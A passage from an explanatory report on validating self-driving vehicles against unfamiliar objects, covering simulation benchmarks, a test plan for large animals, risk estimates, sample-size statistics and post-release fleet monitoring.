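| Trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road | Scores 27% lower for the best system, 70% lower for the worst |
| A wall blocks the road, usually with a picture of a road on it | Scores fall from about 100 to 0 |

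The systems performed best when they only had to slow down for something ahead. Two of them were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles. One tended to detect an animal as a pedestrian if its legs were clearly visible and looked human. It responded correctly because of this chance resemblance, so a test that included only deer would have overstated its ability.

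The one system with lidar also hit obstacles that were plainly visible in its lidar data, so checking that the sensors receive a signal from an object is not enough. On other routes, PlanT 2.0 swerved around a mailbox that was not in its way, so a test also needs strange objects that the vehicle should simply pass.

The researchers wrote a rule-based driver with full knowledge of the simulation to check whether the altered routes could be driven at all. It succeeded on 95% of them, so most of the failures were avoidable. The systems tested were research systems, so the results do not show how a commercial robotaxi would perform.

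People can think of only so many strange situations, so researchers have begun to automate the search. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, used two language models to look for room layouts that would make a simulated robot fail. The robot had to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. One model proposed layouts, the other criticised them, and the first revised them. The simulator then ran each layout 50 times. If the robot often failed or crashed, the software prompted for similar layouts. Otherwise, it prompted for new ones.

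The researchers compared 512 of these layouts with 512 from each of two random generators. The robot failed and collided more often in the language models' layouts. Dense clusters of obstacles near the starting point were especially difficult, and one layout with such a cluster led to 144 collisions in 50 runs. In SOTIF terms, the search turned an unknown hazardous scenario into a known one.

But the language models usually chose the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles, while the random generators varied both numbers. Crowding alone could explain much of the difference, so a fairer comparison would use equally crowded random layouts. The study also did not include roads or object categories. Developers could adapt the method by letting the models vary an unfamiliar object's size, speed and hiding place, and by using incurred severity to decide which scenarios to explore further.

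Simulated sensor data can be unrealistically clean, as with objects inserted into lidar scans. Generated driving worlds may make simulated camera data more realistic. Gerstenecker and colleagues point to Cosmos-Transfer, a 2025 model that can turn a simulator's output into more realistic video, and to methods that rebuild recorded streets so that a virtual car can drive through them. But a generative model trained on few examples of moose may produce one that moves like a horse, and the test would then be least accurate for the rarest objects.

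In *VOLA* (2026), software trained in the CARLA simulator to predict properties that matter for driving, instead of object names, had some success doing so in real scenes and for unfamiliar obstacles. This shows that simulated data can be good enough for training, but not that a vehicle that passes a simulated test will pass the same test on a road.

Developers can measure the gap between simulation and reality by simulating their own track tests. If the car detects a deer dummy at 60 metres on the track but at 80 metres in simulation, the simulator overestimates detection range. They can still use it to test the planner by skipping the simulated sensors and sending the planner a list of objects.

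### A test plan for large animals

*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) suggests defining each ability by a behaviour, the conditions in which the vehicle must show it and measurable criteria for success. Its 21 examples for automated vehicles include responses to pedestrians and emergency vehicles, but none is specific to animals or debris. For this plan, the behaviour is avoiding an unfamiliar large animal on or beside a two-lane road. The conditions are the 36 combinations of approach speed (three speeds up to 45 mph), light (day or night), road surface (dry or wet) and animal movement (standing, walking or bolting).

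At 45 mph, the vehicle needs about 78 metres to stop with gentle braking at 3 m/s². The thresholds below are illustrative:

| Stage | What the testers do | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Data split | Remove all recordings of hoofed animals, and use a different held-out group, such as bears, to set thresholds | No hoofed animals in a manual check of the remaining data |
| Leakage | Search the pretraining images and captions, then repeat the test with a model pretrained without hoofed animals | Both models meet the category requirement |
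| Detection | Replay real recordings of hoofed animals | Continuous tracking from 78 metres, with no gap longer than 0.3 seconds |
| Category | Count the labels given to the same animals and to ordinary roadside objects | At most 1% of animals called static or light debris, and at most 10% of static objects called animals |
| Response | Give the planner the correct category, then a wrong one, then one that keeps changing | Speed and clearance suit an animal in the first case, and the planner does not discard the animal's past positions in the others |
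| Track | Use a deer dummy and an invented object of the same size | Detection distances within 10% of those in simulation |
| Closed loop | Run all 36 combinations in simulation, each paired with a familiar pedestrian and a harmless object | See below |

The closed-loop criterion should compare the vehicle with a reference driver that has perfect information and the same brakes, since no vehicle can avoid a deer that jumps out five metres ahead. The vehicle passes a run if it avoids every collision that the reference driver avoids and, when a collision is unavoidable, hits the animal no more than 5 mph faster than the reference driver would. It must also stay in its lane unless the space it would enter is clear, and brake no harder than 3 m/s² for the harmless object.

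If the vehicle fails the test, developers may fix the problem by training on the hoofed animals they had held out. Those animals can then no longer stand in for unknown hazards, so the next version needs a test with a different branch held out.

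## How much evidence would show that the remaining risk is acceptable?

A vehicle could pass every test in the plan for large animals and still be too dangerous, because the plan covers only some kinds of object and serious injuries are rare. Developers therefore have to estimate how often injuries would occur, decide how much uncertainty to tolerate and check the estimate after release.

### The risk as a product

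Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW assessed a system that drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away from the road. For a short-lived hazard, they multiply how often the scenario occurs by the probabilities of a hazardous behaviour, a collision and an injury. For unknown objects, this becomes

injuries per hour = encounters per hour × chance of an error × chance of a collision after an error × chance of injury in a collision.

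An "error" here means that the vehicle misses the object or puts it in a category that is not cautious enough. The numbers below are illustrative:

| Factor | Estimate | Plausible range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with unknown objects per hour | 0.01 | 0.005–0.02 | Fleet recordings |
| Chance of an error | 0.1 | 0.01–0.3 | Tests with held-out categories |
| Chance that the response then fails and causes a collision | 0.02 | 0.01–0.04 | Simulation and track tests |
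| Chance of serious injury in the collision | 0.05 | 0.025–0.1 | Accident statistics |

The product is 10⁻⁶, or one serious injury per million hours. It leaves out cases where the vehicle assigns the right category but then responds badly, as Cruise's robotaxi did. Those cases need a separate calculation.

The chance of an error is the least certain factor. The top of its range is 30 times the bottom, compared with four times for each of the other factors. Developers can measure it only on objects they have thought of or already encountered.

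*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) proposes estimating the encounter rate, which looks easier to measure, by counting scenarios in driving data recorded under the conditions in which the system will operate. But if a fleet counts only the objects its software detected, the estimated rate will be too low, so the first two factors are harder to separate than they appear in the formula.

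Multiplying averages can also understate the risk. Suppose half of the encounters happen at low speed and half at high speed:

| | Error | Collision after an error | Injury in a collision | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low speed | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.000002 |
| High speed | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.000486 |
| Simple average | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.000100 |

The average of the two products is 0.000244, which is 2.4 times the product of the averages. High speed makes all three problems worse at once, so developers have to calculate the risk at each speed before averaging.

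Werling and colleagues found this pattern in a worked example about an object partly blocking the lane. Their simulation gave 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour, more than seven times the limit for all scenarios together. Speed contributed most to the risk, so they limited how much faster the vehicle could travel than traffic in the next lane, which required no improvement in detection.

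### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a vehicle handles 3,000 unfamiliar objects without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, it would have a 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5% chance of doing this well. The result therefore supports a rate below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n independent trials without a failure is about 3/n.

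A vehicle needs a failure rate well below the limit to be likely to pass such a test. A vehicle with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000 would get through 3,000 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a vehicle would need a rate of about 1 in 28,000.

Developers who extend a test after seeing one failure make it easier to pass. A test planned from the start to allow one failure needs about 4,740 trials. Suppose developers instead run 3,000 trials and continue to 4,740 only if they see exactly one failure. A vehicle can then pass with no failures in 3,000 trials or with one in 4,740. For a vehicle with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this raises the chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Betschinske and colleagues warn against this practice and discuss sequential tests, which set stopping rules in advance.

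### Why 3,000 images are not 3,000 trials

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent. Thirty images of wheelchair users are not thirty independent tests of how software handles unfamiliar objects, because software that misclassifies one wheelchair user is likely to misclassify others.

A standard correction from survey statistics multiplies the required sample by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of images per kind of object and ρ is the correlation between results for images of the same kind. With 30 images per kind and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9. Developers would then need about 11,700 images, from 390 kinds of object, to match 3,000 independent trials.

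Taking more pictures of the same kinds of object soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of images of one kind provides only as much evidence as 1/0.1 = 10 independent trials. Developers would therefore need at least 300 kinds of object to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. This correction is approximate for very rare failures, and developers have to estimate the correlation from their own results.

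The same problem explains why Patel and Jung found their datasets too small. Showing that false detections occur in at most 1 in 100 recorded sequences takes at least 299 independent sequences without one. The validation set of one dataset, nuScenes, contains 6,019 frames but only 150 sequences. Some of those sequences come from the same drive, so the number of independent trials may be lower than 150.

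### Estimating what nobody has seen

Tests on known objects do not show how often vehicles will meet kinds that no one has recorded. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 using an idea from Alan Turing, answers this from the objects a fleet has seen exactly once:

share of future encounters with unseen kinds ≈ number of kinds seen once / total encounters.

If a fleet has had 4,000 encounters with unknown objects and 12 kinds appeared only once, the estimated chance that the next encounter involves a new kind is 12/4,000 = 0.3%. This is because, when each recorded encounter is compared with the other 3,999, exactly 12 involve a kind that does not appear among the others.

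At one encounter per 100 hours, the fleet would meet an unseen kind about once every 33,000 hours. Even if the fleet made an error in every such encounter, the other factors in the example would give 3 × 10⁻⁸ serious injuries per hour, or 3% of the estimated total. This assumes that unseen kinds are no more dangerous than the rest, which the Good-Turing estimate cannot show.

The estimate is also imprecise. By chance, the same fleet could easily have seen 5 or 19 kinds exactly once, which would give estimates of 0.1% or 0.5%. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which applies the same statistics to facts missing from training data, gives a bound that holds for any distribution of kinds. With 4,000 encounters, the bound guarantees with 95% probability only that the unseen share is no more than 2.7 percentage points above its average.

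The method assumes independent encounters drawn from a world that does not change. Driving data can violate this in several ways:

- Ten vehicles may pass the same mattress. If the fleet counts ten encounters, a kind that appeared once looks common, and the estimate is too low.
- Data from January to September contain no Halloween costumes.
- A new type of scooter may go on sale after the recordings end.
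- Test drivers may look for odd objects, so their encounters differ from those of ordinary passengers.

Heavy tails cause a different problem. When there are very many kinds and each is very rare, the estimate can still be right on average, but more driving reduces it only slowly. JHP's *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (2025), a German reliability consultancy's project report, describes a way to measure this. The company fitted a model from reliability engineering, called Crow-AMSAA, to the times at which a test campaign found new driving scenarios. The model assumes that the total number found after t hours follows

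N(t) = atᵇ.

Suppose a campaign finds 100 new kinds of object in its first 1,000 hours and 200 by 4,000 hours. Quadrupling the driving doubled the total, so b = 0.5. The current discovery rate is bN/t = 0.5 × 200/4,000, or one new kind every 40 hours. To reduce it to one every 400 hours, the fleet would have to drive 400,000 hours in all. The model would not predict a sudden rise in the rate when a new product reaches the streets.

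Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treated the question like collecting a full set of football stickers. They added an imaginary scenario type with a chosen frequency to each of four lists of known types, then simulated random draws until every type had appeared. With a frequency of 1 in 1,000, about 3,000 draws were enough 95% of the time for three of the lists, as the rule of three would suggest. The fourth needed about 46,000 because some of its known types occurred only once in 10,000 scenarios, and those had to appear too. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) applies the same approach to motorways.

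Biologists use similar methods to estimate how many species remain unseen. *Data completeness assessment for real-world traffic scenarios* (Celin, 2019) applies these estimators to a database of recorded traffic, which avoids having to assume how often each scenario type occurs.

These methods depend on how finely developers divide objects. If all 12 of the rare kinds were animals and the fleet recorded each one only as "animal", no category would have appeared just once and the estimate would fall to zero. That would be reasonable evidence that the list of coarse categories is complete, but it would not show that the software can put the next unfamiliar animal in the right category.

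Having seen a kind once is also not enough to test it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good-Turing approach to situations that the data contain too rarely for a model to be reliable, with an application to sensing on small devices. Suppose that, besides the 12 kinds seen once, the fleet saw 8 kinds twice and 6 kinds three times. The estimated share of future encounters with kinds that it has seen at most twice is

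(12 + 2 × 8 + 3 × 6) / 4,000 = 1.15%,

almost four times the share for kinds it has never seen.

### Targets and the cost of meeting them

Published limits differ by more than a factor of 100, partly because they cover different harms. The table shows how much driving without a single such event each would require at 95% confidence:

| Basis for the limit | Limit per hour | Hours needed | Time for 1,000 vehicles driving non-stop |
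|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers' severe and fatal injuries, in an illustrative example by Werling and colleagues | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 20 million | 2.3 years |
| A twentieth of the minimum endogenous mortality, a baseline death rate, for someone who drives 400 hours a year | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 million | 14 years |
| Deaths, as proposed in 2017 by the researchers who introduced RSS | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340 years |

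Engineers also use 10⁻⁹ per hour as a target for safety-critical failures. Many of these failures would not kill anyone, so this target can be much stricter than the same limit on deaths. All of these limits apply to the whole vehicle. If developers allot a tenth of the allowed risk to unknown objects, the hours of evidence required increase tenfold.

Lowering the confidence level is the easiest way to shorten the test. The worked example in ISO 21448 uses 67%, which requires 37% as much driving as a 95% level would. Betschinske and colleagues consider this a serious threat to validity unless developers can justify it.

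It is better to test the factors separately. If unknown objects may cause at most 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per hour, testing that limit directly would take 30 million hours. In the first example, the three factors other than the chance of an error multiply to 10⁻⁵, so the system may make an error in at most 1 of every 100 encounters. Developers could support a claim that it meets this limit with 299 independent encounters without an error, which would take about 30,000 hours of driving.

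The saving depends on how well the other three factors are known. If each could be twice as high as estimated, the allowed error rate falls to 1 in 800 encounters and the number of encounters required rises to about 2,400. Combining estimates also lowers the guaranteed level of confidence. Betschinske and colleagues note that if two estimates each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the combined confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 90%.

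The assumed error rate of 1 in 10 would fail this test badly. Developers could bring the estimated risk down to the limit either by cutting the classifier's error rate to 1 in 100 or by making the vehicle slow down early enough that an error leads to a collision in 0.2% of cases instead of 2%.

Redundant sensors can also reduce the amount of testing needed. In an example by Werling and colleagues, a vehicle brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor never misses the pedestrian, another misses once and the third misses twice. If the sensors fail independently, the vehicle fails in about 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters. Without assuming independence, it would take about 100,000 encounters to support that rate. But if 1 encounter in 10,000 involved an object that all three sensors missed, the true failure rate would be ten times as high,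 and a test of 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of including no such object. Such shared failures are quite plausible for unfamiliar objects.

Developers can also test where unfamiliar objects are common, such as near farms or festivals, and then correct the results for how much more often those objects appear there. If animals are ten times as frequent on the test route as in normal service, each failure involving an animal counts as a tenth of a failure. Betschinske and colleagues found no published road test that had calculated such a correction. They reviewed ten ways to reduce testing and concluded that all had gaps or other substantial shortcomings and that none could fully replace road testing.

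### Whether a result holds in other conditions

The usual summary score did not reveal the failures that Patel and Jung found when they used clear-weather thresholds in rain. In one comparison, the average share of wrong detections per frame rose from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain, but the score, which measures how well the software's uncertainty separates right from wrong detections, stayed at about 0.85.

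Some uncertainty thresholds appeared to keep wrong detections within 1% after a change of condition, at least when Patel and Jung treated frames as independent. But those thresholds accepted at most 29% of the correct detections. A planner that received only the accepted detections would miss most of the cars the detector had found. Developers therefore need a second target for missed objects.

Testing each combination of conditions separately takes many trials. The plan for large animals had 36 combinations, and showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 in each would take 36 × 299 = 10,764 trials. To be 95% confident that all 36 claims are true, developers would have to divide the 5% chance of error among them, which raises the total to about 23,600. They could group conditions that affect the vehicle in the same way, but they would need evidence that the grouping is right.

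### Monitoring in service

Once the vehicles are on the road, the fleet can check the estimates. In the first example, a serious injury happens once in a million hours, a collision once in 50,000 hours and a detection or category error once in 1,000 hours. A company that counts errors can therefore notice a problem long before injuries reveal it. To do so, it would need to log:

- every object marked "unknown", with its category, the software's confidence and the distance at first detection;
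- every change of category, and whether the planned speed or path changed with it;
- near misses, such as hard braking for an object or passing it with too little clearance;
- a random sample of ordinary driving, which people or a larger model label afterwards.

The random sample is necessary because an object that the vehicle never detected does not appear in the first two logs and may not appear in the third.

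The company should decide in advance what will trigger a restriction. Suppose it expects one near miss with an unknown object per 10,000 hours and its fleet drives 50,000 hours a week, so it should see about five a week. If it investigates whenever there are 12 or more in a week, chance alone will cause a false alarm about once every three and a half years. If the true rate doubles, each week has a 30% chance of reaching 12, so the company would probably notice within about a month.

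BMW's framework includes a local version of this. A team works around the clock to review every case in which a vehicle in the fleet brought itself to a controlled stop. If these stops cluster unexpectedly in a region or on a stretch of road, the system must be shut down there immediately under set criteria. A company could treat unknown objects similarly, for example by stopping night driving in an area where its vehicles keep failing to detect deer.

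A company should respond to some events without waiting for a statistical trigger. If a vehicle drives over a person it never detected, the company should restrict the fleet until it knows the cause, and recall the software if the cause is a defect that could recur elsewhere. With a limit set in advance, Waymo might have acted before the sixteenth collision with a gate, chain or similar barrier.

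### What a software update does to old evidence

Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system can change its behaviour enough to make earlier results unrepresentative. Suppose a fleet drives 200,000 hours a month and receives new software every month. If no evidence from earlier versions carries over, a month without a serious injury supports only the claim that the serious-injury rate is below 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That limit is 100 times the human benchmark used by Werling and colleagues.

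The risk product helps show which evidence developers can keep after a software update. An update does not change how often mattresses fall off lorries or how badly a collision at 20 mph injures a pedestrian. It can change the chance of an error and the chance that the response fails, so developers have to test those again. If the update adds classes, they also have to recount the unknown objects, because a deer is no longer unknown once the software has been trained on deer.

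Replaying old recordings through the new software retests detection and categorization with little effort, but it doesn't retest the response. Bayesian statistics can give old results partial weight, but there is no standard method for choosing that weight. Betschinske and colleagues recommend giving old results no weight until such a method exists.

Old recordings also lose value as tests once developers have used them to fix a failure. Werling and colleagues recommend restricting the development team's access to validation data. A company could also set aside some of each month's new recordings to test the next release, then retire them once engineers have seen the results.
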